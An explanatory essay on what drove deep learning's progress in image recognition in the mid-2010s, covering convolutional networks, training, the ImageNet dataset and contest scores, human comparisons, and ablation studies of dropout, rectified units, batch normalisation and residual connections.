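# What drove deep learning's progress in vision in the mid-2010s, and where its technical limits lie

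## How a network learns to recognise images, and what has to be explained

Image recognition means getting a computer to name what a photograph shows. For decades, engineers decided by hand which visual patterns the computer should measure. Since 2012 the usual method has been deep learning, in which a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers, learns those numbers from labelled photographs. By 2017 carmakers and chip firms were building driving systems on it. Labelled data, computing power and training methods all improved over the same years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the progress. The systems also kept making mistakes that few people would make.

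### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. In a greyscale image, each number gives the brightness of one point, or pixel, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. Nothing in the grid marks where a car ends and the road begins, and if the car moves slightly to the left, thousands of the numbers change.

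A convolutional network is a neural network that slides small learned filters across an image, so that the same pattern is detected wherever it appears. Each filter is a little grid of numbers called weights. At every position the computer multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. Take a strip of dark asphalt (brightness 10) next to a white lane marking (brightness 200), and a filter three pixels high and three wide:

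$$
\text{image} = \begin{bmatrix} 10 & 10 & 10 & 200 & 200 & 200 \\ 10 & 10 & 10 & 200 & 200 & 200 \\ 10 & 10 & 10 & 200 & 200 & 200 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \text{filter} = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}
$$

At the far left the filter covers only asphalt. Each row gives (−1 × 10) + (0 × 10) + (1 × 10) = 0, so the total is 0. One step to the right, the filter's last column lies on paint, each row gives −10 + 0 + 200 = 190, and the three rows add up to 570. The next position gives 570 again, and the last one, which is all paint, gives 0. The output is therefore 0, 570, 570, 0: large at the edge of the marking and zero elsewhere. Adding 30 to every pixel leaves the output as it was, because the weights sum to zero. A horizontal edge also produces zero, so the network needs other filters for those. (The name is a little loose. According to Dive into Deep Learning's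 *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of a free online textbook, the accurate term for this operation is cross-correlation.)

A layer of the network applies many filters, and each filter produces its own output grid. A function then replaces every negative number with zero. Without a step like this, any number of layers would be equivalent to one big weighted sum. Many networks also shrink the grids between layers by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The next layer's filters run over these grids instead of the raw pixels, so they can combine edges into corners and textures, and later layers can combine those into something like a wheel. A "deep" network is one with many layers. The last layer produces a score for each class the network can assign.

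Applying the same filter at every position greatly reduces the number of weights. A 3×3 filter over three colour grids has 27 weights, while a unit with a separate weight for every number in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image would have 150,528. That unit would also have to learn to detect lane markings on the left and on the right separately.

### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights, so the first scores are worthless. To improve them the computer needs a measure of how wrong they are, which researchers call the loss. It first turns the scores $z_k$ into probabilities,

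$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and then takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Suppose the network gives "car" a score of 2, "pedestrian" 1 and "traffic light" 0. The probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the photograph shows a car, the loss is 0.41. If it shows a pedestrian, the loss is 1.41.

Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For each weight $w$ the computer works out the gradient, meaning how fast the loss $L$ would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

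$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice, each step uses the average gradient over a small batch of images, and training repeats the step many thousands of times.

The obvious way to find the gradients would be to nudge one weight, run the network again and see what happened to the loss. With 60 million weights that means 60 million runs for one step. Backpropagation finds all the gradients in a single pass from the output back to the input. In the example, with "pedestrian" as the right answer, the gradients for the three scores are the probabilities themselves, except that the correct class has 1 subtracted: 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. A step against them raises the pedestrian score and lowers the other two. Now go back a layer. If a score is $z = w_2 h$, and $h = w_1 x$ comes from the layer before, the chain rule of calculus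 gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\, h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\, w_2\, x.$$

Both expressions contain $\partial L / \partial z$, so the computer calculates it once and passes it backwards, repeating this at every layer down to the first filters. This process produces filters much like the lane-edge one above, although nobody specified an edge detector.

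All of this is multiplication and addition. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. The lane-edge filter needs 17 FLOPs at each position (nine multiplications and eight additions). A more realistic layer, with 64 filters running over 64 input grids of 224 by 224, needs about 3.7 billion FLOPs for one image.

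Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work because each of that layer's 3.2 million outputs can be computed without waiting for the others. An ordinary processor has a few fast cores that are good at long sequences of varied instructions. A GPU, which chipmakers developed to draw video-game scenes, has hundreds or thousands of simpler units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers at once. Suppose a network uses a billion FLOPs to classify an image and three billion to learn from it, and training goes through 1.28 million images 90 times. The total is about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. A processor that sustains 50 billion FLOPs a second would take 80 days, and a GPU that sustains a trillion would take four. The shorter wait also lets a researcher try far more ideas in a year.

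### Vision before 2012

In the older approach, people designed the features, which are measurements taken from the image, and a fairly simple learning algorithm then used them to sort images into classes. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)*, most progress in those years came from cleverer ideas for features, and the learning algorithm was often an afterthought.

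The first winners of the ImageNet contest, an annual image recognition competition that began in 2010, show what such a system looked like. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers' account of the contest, report that the 2010 winner, from the company NEC, combined two hand-designed features, SIFT and LBP. SIFT divides a small patch of the image into sixteen cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell, which makes 128 numbers. LBP records which of a pixel's neighbours are brighter than it is. A coding step then merged the descriptions of all the patches into one long list for the whole image, and a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the boundary leaving the widest margin between two groups of points, classified the images. The 2011 winner, from Xerox,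 had the same outline but a different coding step, Fisher vectors, which record how an image's patches deviate from typical ones.

These systems learned from data only in their later stages. If the features left out the detail that separates one breed of cat from another, no later classifier could recover it. A network that learns its filters from the pixels doesn't have this fixed limit, but it has far more numbers to set. The switch was abrupt for the people who had built the older tools. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) recalls that his previous textbook, published in 2018, took him twelve years to write and was somewhat obsolete as soon as it was printed.

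The winning idea was old, however. Kunihiko Fukushima presented the neocognitron, a layered network with sliding filters, in 1979. David Rumelhart and colleagues popularised backpropagation in 1986, though Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying calculation in his master's thesis in 1970. Between 1988 and 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues combined sliding filters with backpropagation in a series of convolutional networks that read handwritten digits, and banks used one of them in cash machines.

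The approach did not spread to ordinary photographs until 2012. Dive into Deep Learning gives three reasons for the delay: the hardware of the 1990s was too weak for large networks with many layers, datasets were still small, and researchers lacked several techniques needed to train such networks at all, such as good rules for choosing the initial weights. This is a textbook's retrospective explanation, which no one had tested at the time, but it does identify possible causes.

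### The making of ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, set out to end the shortage of data. Her team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that "husky" sits under "working dog", which sits under "dog". WordNet has around 80,000 noun sets. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) announced the plan to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 photographs each, around 50 million in all. At that point the team had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories.

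Finding candidate images was easier than checking them. The team sent each category's synonyms to several image search engines, added the parent category's name where it helped ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeated the queries in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced an average of more than 10,000 images per category, but only about one search result in ten was accurate, so people had to check every image.

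*Where have we been?* (Fei-Fei and Deng, 2017), the slides of a talk looking back on the project, lists three attempts at labelling the images. The first relied on undergraduates. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates in each, three checks per image and two images a second, the job would have taken one person 600 million seconds, or 19 years without a break. The second let algorithms do part of the labelling, but the team objected that a machine-made dataset can only be as good as the best algorithms of its day. The third, which worked, used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010.

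Each worker saw a definition and a set of candidate images and marked those that contained the object. Since people make mistakes and disagree, several voted on each image, with the number of votes depending on how hard the category was. For each category, at least ten people first judged a sample of images, and their votes were used to build a table of how likely an image was to belong to the category, given its votes. In Deng and colleagues' table, two votes in favour and none against mean a 97% chance that the image shows a cat, but only an 83% chance for a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining image until the confidence passed a set threshold. An independent group checked 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the labels were correct on average.

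By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. It never reached 50 million images, but it was still far larger than any other dataset of comparable quality. PASCAL VOC, the leading contest before it, had 20 classes and 19,737 images in 2010.

The contest used only part of the collection. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the organisers chose 1,000 categories such that none was an ancestor of another, because "dog" and "husky" could otherwise both be right. They drew the first set at random in 2010 and removed obscure entries by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 categories, dropping ones such as "New Zealand beach" that have no clear outline in a picture, and in 2012 they replaced 90 with dog breeds. The list then stayed fixed, with 120 dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so the contest partly rewarded the ability to tell dogs apart, a demanding but peculiar visual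 skill. The objects were also rather large, and filled far more of the picture than a pedestrian far down a road would. In an average category the object filled 35.8% of the picture, against 24.1% in PASCAL VOC.

### Test sets and error measures

A network with millions of weights can come close to memorising its training images, so its score on those images is a poor measure of how well it handles new ones. Researchers therefore split their data into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between designs, for instance between two learning rates. A researcher who tries fifty designs will pick one that happens to suit the validation images, so the final measurement uses the third part, the test set. From 2012 to 2014 the ImageNet contest had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers kept the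 test labels secret, and teams sent their predictions to a server for marking.

The main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the model's five best guesses. For $N$ images it is

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} d_{ij},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is 0 if the $j$-th of the five guesses for image $i$ is right and 1 if it is wrong. Top-1 error counts only the first guess. Five guesses may look generous, but each photograph carries a single label whatever else is in it. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of an image labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple: a program that answered "apple" first would be wrong under top-1 through no fault of its own. Random guessing would still score a top-5 error of 99.5%. The organisers also tried top-1 error and a measure that punished confusing a dog with a ship more than confusing two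 dogs. All three put the entries in the same order, and from 2012 they used only top-5.

They also checked the labels of 1,500 test images and found 5 errors. Like the workers' votes, this check concerned whether the named object was present, so an image could pass even if another name fit it equally well.

### Generalisation, distribution shift and robustness

Generalisation is how well a model performs on examples it was not trained on. A network trained to find pedestrians in photographs of a city's streets generalises if it also finds them in new photographs of those streets, taken with the same camera in similar weather. A model has overfitted when its error is much higher on new images than on the training images. Fei-Fei and Deng include the textbook graph of overfitting, in which training error keeps falling as a model gains capacity, while error on new images falls at first and then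 rises. They proposed more data as the solution. In road video, frames a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, so splitting them at random would put near-copies of the training images into the test set. Splitting the frames by journey avoids this.

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. If the same pedestrian detector is used in a northern town in January, its images will show snow on the kerbs, low sun and people in heavy hoods. Its test score from the first city could be excellent and correctly measured, yet still be a poor guide to its performance in the northern town.

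A model's robustness is how much of its accuracy it keeps when the input changes but the right answer doesn't. A stop sign is still a stop sign with rain on the lens, a faded corner, or a sticker designed to fool the network. A model can be robust to the rain and fail on the sticker, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the kind of change.

The ImageNet contest measured generalisation in the first and narrowest sense. The organisers gathered new photographs for validation and testing using the same method as for the training images, and divided them between the two sets at random. This was sensible for a fair competition, but it meant that a falling error rate was not, by itself, evidence of how well networks would handle snow or stickers.

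The first question is why a method from the 1980s began to win in 2012. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* credits three things that came together that year: a dataset of a million labelled images, GPUs that cut training from months to days, and better ways of training deep networks. The contest had already offered more than a million training images in 2010 and 2011, when hand-designed features won, so data on that scale was not enough on its own. The timing alone doesn't show how much the GPUs and the better training methods added, or how far they would have got with less data. The second question is which failures of these networks have lasted as data and computing power grew, and whether they come from gaps in the training images or from the method itself.

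## What the contest record and the participants' accounts show

Every team in the ImageNet contest could train on the same photographs, and the organisers scored all entries in a given year against the same labels. The results therefore show fairly precisely when networks began to win and by how much.

### The winning scores, 2010 to 2017

The table gives the lowest top-5 error each year among entries that used only the contest's own training images. Russakovsky and colleagues report the figures up to 2014. The 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning* (He, 2015), slides by Kaiming He of Microsoft, whose team won that year. For 2016, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the organisers' overview, gives only a rounded number. The 2017 figure is from ImageNet's published results page.

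| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall from the year before | Share of the previous error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 points | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 points | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 points | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 points | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 points | 46% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 points | 17% |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 0.7 points | 23% |

AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, won in 2012 and brought the largest fall in the error rate, measured in percentage points. Google's GoogLeNet in 2014 and Microsoft's ResNet in 2015 (3.57% error before rounding) each removed a larger share of the remaining error than AlexNet had.

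Sources often give AlexNet's error as 15.3% instead of 16.4%. Both numbers are correct because the Toronto team submitted several entries. It scored 16.4% when training on the contest images alone and 15.3% when it added images from ImageNet's autumn 2011 release. The company Clarifai likewise scored 11.7% in 2013 with contest data alone and 11.2% with outside data. A series that lists 15.3% and 11.2% alongside the other years' winners therefore mixes entries that used outside data with entries that didn't.

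A third figure for AlexNet is more useful for comparison with the older methods. In Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the error is 17.0% on the test images of the 2010 contest, where the winner had scored 28.2%. The organisers changed some categories between 2010 and 2012, so this is the cleaner comparison: the same contest data, and 11 points less error. (It has a small flaw. The organisers had released the 2010 test labels by then, so nobody marked this result blind.)

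AlexNet's lead in 2012 was far too large to be luck. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the test images, with replacement, and recalculated each team's error on each one. AlexNet's error stayed between 16.0% and 16.8% in 99.9% of the samples. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's on a slightly different set of categories, so without AlexNet the 2012 contest would have shown no improvement.

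Other teams quickly switched to deep convolutional networks, which the vast majority of entries used in 2013 and almost all used in 2014. The contest also grew, from 29 entries in 2012 to 172 in 2016, by Park and colleagues' count. The best score is likely to be better when there are more entries, so this growth may account for a little of the later progress.

### One person's score

Russakovsky and colleagues also measured how well people do on the contest task. They built a web page that showed a test image beside a list of the 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs of each, and asked a person to choose five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mainly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the team relied on two annotators who had practised.

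The first annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute. This annotator's top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The difference is about 25 images, and a lead that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time if the two were equally good. The second annotator practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, with an error of 12.0% against GoogLeNet's 5.8%. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list.

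The "human-level" error of 5.1% on ImageNet is the score of one well-practised person, and it partly measures how well that person had learned the list of categories. Of the first annotator's mistakes, 28 came from confusing similar species or breeds and 18 from not knowing that a category was available. GoogLeNet made only 7 mistakes of the first kind. It made 22 errors on objects that were very small or thin in the picture, such as sunglasses on a standing person, and 13 on photographs that someone had altered with a colour or contrast filter. The annotator missed no object because it was small or thin. The annotator also correctly labelled about 70 of the roughly 100 images that GoogLeNet got wrong.

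A few months later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) combined the predictions of six networks and reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, below the human figure of 5.1%. They claimed in the subtitle to have surpassed human-level performance. But the human figure came from 1,500 images, so chance alone makes it uncertain by about 1.1 points in either direction. The 0.16-point lead is too small to show whether the networks or humans were better, even at this task.

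Kaiming He and colleagues were more careful in the text of their paper than in its subtitle. They wrote that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general", and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people find trivial. Error rates also varied widely between categories. The networks made no top-5 errors in 113 of the 1,000 categories, but missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights.

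### Wrong labels and small leads

By 2017 the winning error was so low that wrong labels began to matter. The organisers checked 1,500 test images and found about 5 wrong labels, or 0.3%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.8%. At the observed rate, about 330 of the 100,000 test images would be mislabelled. The 2017 winner, a team from the company Momenta and the University of Oxford, had an error of 2.251% and the runner-up 2.481%, a difference of 230 images.

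A wrong label usually counts as an error for both teams, so it raises both error rates without changing the gap between them. Wrong labels can change who won only if one network reproduces the labellers' mistakes more often than the other. Zero error was never a sensible goal, because a network that reached it would have learned some of those mistakes.

Pictures with several objects are probably a bigger problem, because the label names only one of them and a program has to predict which. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 24 of GoogLeNet's errors to this, or 1.6% of the 1,500 images. The 2017 winner's error from all causes was only 2.25%. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because later networks may have become better at predicting which object the labellers chose, but a good part of the remaining error could well have come from such pictures. In that case, the last improvements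 in the table are weaker evidence of progress in vision than the earlier ones.

### How the participants explain 2012

Fei-Fei Li's explanation starts with data. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," she said in a 2024 interview at the Computer History Museum in California, where she also credited neural networks and GPU computing. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, quotes the interview and draws on her memoir. According to the memoir, a mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea of a huge dataset much too far, and after two contests with only small gains she had begun to agree: "If ImageNet was a bet, it was time to start wondering if we'd lost." She was right that data would matter, but the 2012 result astonished her because she had thought neural networks were outdated.

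*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a museum curator's account, reports that Sutskever believed as a student that networks would perform better with more data, and that in 2011 he persuaded his fellow student Krizhevsky to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky already had code for running convolutional networks on GPUs. He extended it to use several GPUs at once, ran it on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. Hinton joked to the museum that "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work", and that he himself got the Nobel Prize. Making it work took a year of skilled trial and error, which the usual list of data, chips and methods leaves out.

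In 2009, Hinton's group trained a speech recognition network on Nvidia chips and got better results than he had expected. He later told the *New Yorker*, as quoted by Understanding AI, that he then wrote to Nvidia to say he had just told a thousand researchers to buy its cards and to ask for a free one, but the company refused.

Hsu concludes that networks, data and GPUs each needed the others, which fits both the long delay after the 1990s and the small gains in the contests of 2010 and 2011. Understanding AI reports that LeCun's digit-reading network of 1998 had 60,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had 60 million. Hsu also describes DanNet, a convolutional network that Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained on GPUs. It won four image recognition contests in 2011, but on smaller datasets, and most vision researchers carried on as before.

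DanNet complicates this account because it won, but not in a contest that other researchers cared about. Its case is therefore better evidence of what persuaded them than of what made networks accurate. ImageNet may have mattered both as training material and as a public test that was hard to dismiss. Even so, Hsu writes that veteran vision researchers remained unconvinced when Krizhevsky presented the ImageNet result in Florence in October 2012, while LeCun, who was in the audience, called it a turning point.

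The participants' accounts also call for caution because people tend to stress what they worked on. Russakovsky and colleagues, who built the contest, write that so much training data made it possible to learn directly from images, and mention efficient code and GPUs in brackets. Kaiming He and colleagues, who design networks, attribute the gains mainly to more powerful models and better ways of preventing overfitting, and list large datasets as one item under the second heading. Hinton reviewed Hsu's text before publication. These people may all be right, but they all had a part in the success, and museums rarely publish articles about researchers who persisted just as stubbornly with ideas that failed. Sutskever's belief is somewhat better evidence than the rest because he acted on it before the result was known, although the account of it dates from 2025.

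### Checking the explanations against the scores

The contest's training images stayed the same from 2012 to 2017, while the winning error fell from 16.4% to 2.25%. More labelled photographs can't explain that improvement, since the winning teams in the table had no more of them. The 1.28 million training images may still have been necessary for any of it. The test images also stayed the same, so after hundreds of entries some of the progress may have been adaptation to them. Measuring how much would require testing the models on newly collected photographs.

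Outside data made a modest difference to the teams that tried it. AlexNet's error fell by 1.1 percentage points and Clarifai's by 0.5. In 2017 a team from the National University of Singapore and the company Qihoo 360 reduced its error from 2.74% to 2.71%. The best 2014 entry with outside data had an error of 11.4%, much higher than that of GoogLeNet, which used none. These comparisons are weak because the teams chose what data to add and may also have changed other things.

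Russakovsky and colleagues made a more careful attempt to divide the credit for progress in another part of the contest, object detection. There a program has to find every object in a picture and draw a box around it, and its score, mean average precision, is higher when it finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The winning score rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014, but the organisers had also enlarged the training set. Results from a University of Amsterdam team separate the effects of the two changes. Its 2013 system scored 22.6% when trained on the 2013 images and 26.3% when trained on the larger 2014 set. Its 2014 system, trained on the larger set, scored 32.0%. The extra images therefore added about 4 points and the new system about 6. In three similar comparisons with other systems or other added images, more data added between 1 and 3.5 points. The organisers concluded that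 new algorithms produced most of the year's progress, though they added that still more data would probably help too.

Knowing AlexNet's method was not enough either. In 2013 a team from Saint Petersburg State University listed AlexNet among the work it built on and had the same training images, but its error was 20.9%, worse than AlexNet's a year earlier. Several teams that cited AlexNet in 2014 still had errors of 16% to 18%. This fits Hsu's account of the year Krizhevsky spent making adjustments.

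The contest tables don't list computing power. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards. Kaiming He and colleagues trained each of their large networks on four or eight, which took three to four weeks. Their designs were also better, so a drop in error on the same photographs could come from the design, the extra computing, or faster chips letting researchers try more designs.

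## Experiments that change the network or the training method

The contest scores don't show which changes helped an entry win, because a winning team had usually changed many things at once. Researchers separate the effects with ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component of a system and measure the effect. If the training images, test images and the rest of the network stay the same, any change in error beyond chance comes from that component.

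### AlexNet, part by part

AlexNet takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and has eight layers with weights. The first five are convolutional. The last three are fully connected, which means that every unit has its own weight for every number the previous layer produces. The filter sizes that Krizhevsky and colleagues list are enough to work out where the 60 million weights are:

| Layer | Contents | Weights |
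|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11 | 35,000 |
| Convolutional 2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 | 307,000 |
| Convolutional 3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 885,000 |
| Convolutional 4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 664,000 |
| Convolutional 5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 | 442,000 |
| Fully connected 6 | 4,096 units | 37.7 million |
| Fully connected 7 | 4,096 units | 16.8 million |
| Fully connected 8 | 1,000 units, one per class | 4.1 million |

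About 96% of the weights are in the fully connected layers, and each convolutional layer has roughly 1% or less. Yet removing any one convolutional layer made the results worse.

AlexNet's top-5 error of 17.0% on the 2010 test images went with a top-1 error of 37.5%. (An abstract by Krizhevsky and colleagues on the conference website lists 18.9% and 39.7%. The lower figures are those of the final paper.) The team measured what four components contributed:

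| Component | Fall in top-1 error | Fall in top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many filters, spread over two graphics cards | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Random colour changes | over 1 point | not reported |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

The extra filters make the network larger. Response normalisation divides each filter's output by a number that grows with the outputs of neighbouring filters at the same position, so a strong response weakens those beside it. The colour changes shift the colours of each training image slightly and at random, because an object stays the same under different light. Overlapping pooling keeps the largest value in each block, where blocks are three units wide and start two units apart.

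If these gains simply add up, they come to about 4.5 points. AlexNet's lead over the 2010 winner, which had a top-1 error of 47.2%, was 9.7 points, so the ablations leave more than half of it unexplained. The techniques without an ablation include two that the team considered vital against overfitting, dropout and random cropping. Random cropping cuts a 224 by 224 patch from a random place in each 256 by 256 training image and sometimes mirrors it, which gives about 2,000 versions of every photograph. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that without it they would have had to use much smaller networks.

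### Dropout

At each training step, dropout sets the output of every unit in a chosen layer to zero with probability one half. A unit therefore can't depend on any particular other unit to correct its mistakes, and has to detect something that is useful in combination with many different sets of units. After training, all the units are active, on average twice as many as during training, so dropout halves their outputs to compensate. The effect is similar to averaging the predictions of a huge number of networks that share their weights.

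Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, tested dropout first on handwritten digits. The best published result for a standard network without special tricks was 160 mistakes on 10,000 test images. Dropout and a cap on the size of the weights reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a random fifth of the pixels reduced it to about 110. On the ImageNet photographs from 2010, dropout reduced the top-1 error of a forerunner of AlexNet from 48.6% to 42.4%.

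That is 6.2 points, more than all four components in the table above, but it isn't clear that dropout alone produced the gain. The main text describes a single network trained with and without dropout. According to an appendix, however, the version without dropout also lacked two large fully connected layers, which helped a great deal with dropout but overfitted badly and made results worse without it. The 6.2 points would then measure the combined effect of dropout and those layers. Hinton and colleagues also measured dropout's effect on the design that performed best with it, which probably favours dropout.

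### Gradients that shrink on the way back

At every layer, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a weight and by the slope of the function that follows the weighted sum. For a long time that function was usually an S-shaped curve such as the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad \sigma'(x) = \sigma(x)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(x)\bigr) \le \frac{1}{4}.$$

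The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, when $x$ is zero. Ten layers therefore multiply the gradient by at most $0.25^{10}$, or about one millionth, not counting the effect of the weights. As a result, the early layers, where the edge detectors should form, hardly learn. Weights above 4 could compensate in principle, but large weights also produce large sums, where the sigmoid is almost flat (its slope at $x = 5$ is 0.0066).

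AlexNet used rectified units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Their slope is 1 for any positive input, so the gradient passes through an active unit without shrinking. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared them with tanh, an S-shaped function, in a four-layer network trained on small images. The rectified version reached 25% training error several times faster. They did not compare final accuracy in this experiment. The faster training let them experiment with networks that would otherwise have taken too long to train.

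Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, later measured how the choice of activation function affects accuracy. They trained variants of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, on ImageNet photographs reduced to 128 pixels so that one run took a day. Top-1 accuracy was 47.1% with rectified units and 40.1% with tanh. With sigmoids, the loss never began to fall. A version with no activation function still reached 38.9%, presumably because taking the largest value in each pooling block was enough to stop the layers collapsing into one weighted sum.

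A rectified unit never learns if its input is negative for every training image, because its output and gradient are then always zero. The starting weights therefore matter. Hinton and colleagues tried different spreads of random weights until one worked, which usually took a few attempts, and added a positive constant to each unit's input.

A short calculation replaces the guessing. Suppose a unit adds up $n$ inputs with random weights of standard deviation $s$, and rectification then removes the negative half of the results. The typical size of the signal changes at each layer by a factor of

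$$s\sqrt{n/2}.$$

A 3 × 3 filter over 256 feature maps has $n = 2{,}304$ inputs. If the initial weights have standard deviation $s = 0.01$, as in AlexNet, each such layer multiplies the signal by about 0.34, and ten layers shrink it about 50,000-fold. Setting $s = \sqrt{2/n}$, here 0.029, keeps the signal about the same size from layer to layer. Kaiming He and colleagues derived this rule in their 2015 paper on rectifiers and used it to train a 30-layer network that did not learn under the older rule, $s = \sqrt{1/n}$. The 30-layer network was still less accurate than one with 14 layers.

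### Batch normalisation

Good starting weights don't stay good, because every training step changes them. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google proposed rescaling the signals throughout training. For each quantity in the network, the computer takes its values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ across the current batch of images, finds their mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and calculates

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\hat{x}_i + \beta.$$

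The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If four images produce the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and the variance are both 5, and the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with its other weights, so it can undo the normalisation wherever that helps. After training, the network uses fixed averages from training instead of the batch's mean and variance, because the label for one photograph shouldn't depend on the others in its batch.

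Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, report that a leading ImageNet network reached its previous accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps and went on to exceed it. However, this result reflects several changes made together. Normalisation allowed much higher learning rates, and Mishkin and colleagues point out that the original experiments also weakened other protections against overfitting, changed the learning-rate schedule and reshuffled the training images. When they added only batch normalisation to a small-image GoogLeNet, accuracy fell from 61.9% to about 60%.

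Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalisation speeds up training because it reduces shifts in the distribution of each layer's inputs, which the layer otherwise has to keep adapting to as earlier layers change. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this explanation by adding random shifts and rescalings after the normalisation, different at every training step. This made the inputs to each layer very unstable, yet the networks trained almost as well as with ordinary batch normalisation. The result is strong evidence against the original explanation, though it does not cast doubt on the speed-up itself. Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation instead makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so training can safely take larger steps.

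The best position for batch normalisation is also hard to reconcile with the original reasoning. Ioffe and Szegedy put it before the rectified units, where they expected the distribution to be more stable. When Mishkin and colleagues tested both positions in CaffeNet, it added less than a point of accuracy before the units and 2.8 points after them.

### Residual connections

In principle, adding layers to a network should never increase its training error. A 34-layer network could match an 18-layer one if its 16 extra layers passed their input on unchanged. But in the experiments behind ResNet, Kaiming He and colleagues found that a plain 18-layer network had a top-1 error of 27.9% on ImageNet's validation images, while a plain 34-layer network had an error of 28.5%. The deeper network also had the higher error on the training images, which rules out overfitting. Gradient descent failed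 to find weights as good as the shallower network's, even though such weights existed.

Their remedy was the residual connection, a shortcut that adds a block's input to its output:

$$y = x + F(x).$$

Here $F$ is usually two or three convolutional layers. A block can pass its input through almost unchanged by keeping $F$ close to zero, whereas plain layers would have to learn to reproduce their input. The shortcut also helps preserve the gradient, because the slope of the block is $1 + F'(x)$. If $F'$ were 0.1 in each of ten blocks, the gradient would shrink ten-billion-fold in a plain chain but grow by a factor of 2.6 in a chain with shortcuts.

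Adding shortcuts reduced the 34-layer network's error from 28.5% to 25.0%. The shortcuts added no weights and almost no arithmetic, so this ablation isolates their effect unusually well. They changed the 18-layer network's final error by less than 0.1 percentage points, so testing them only on that network would have missed their benefit to accuracy.

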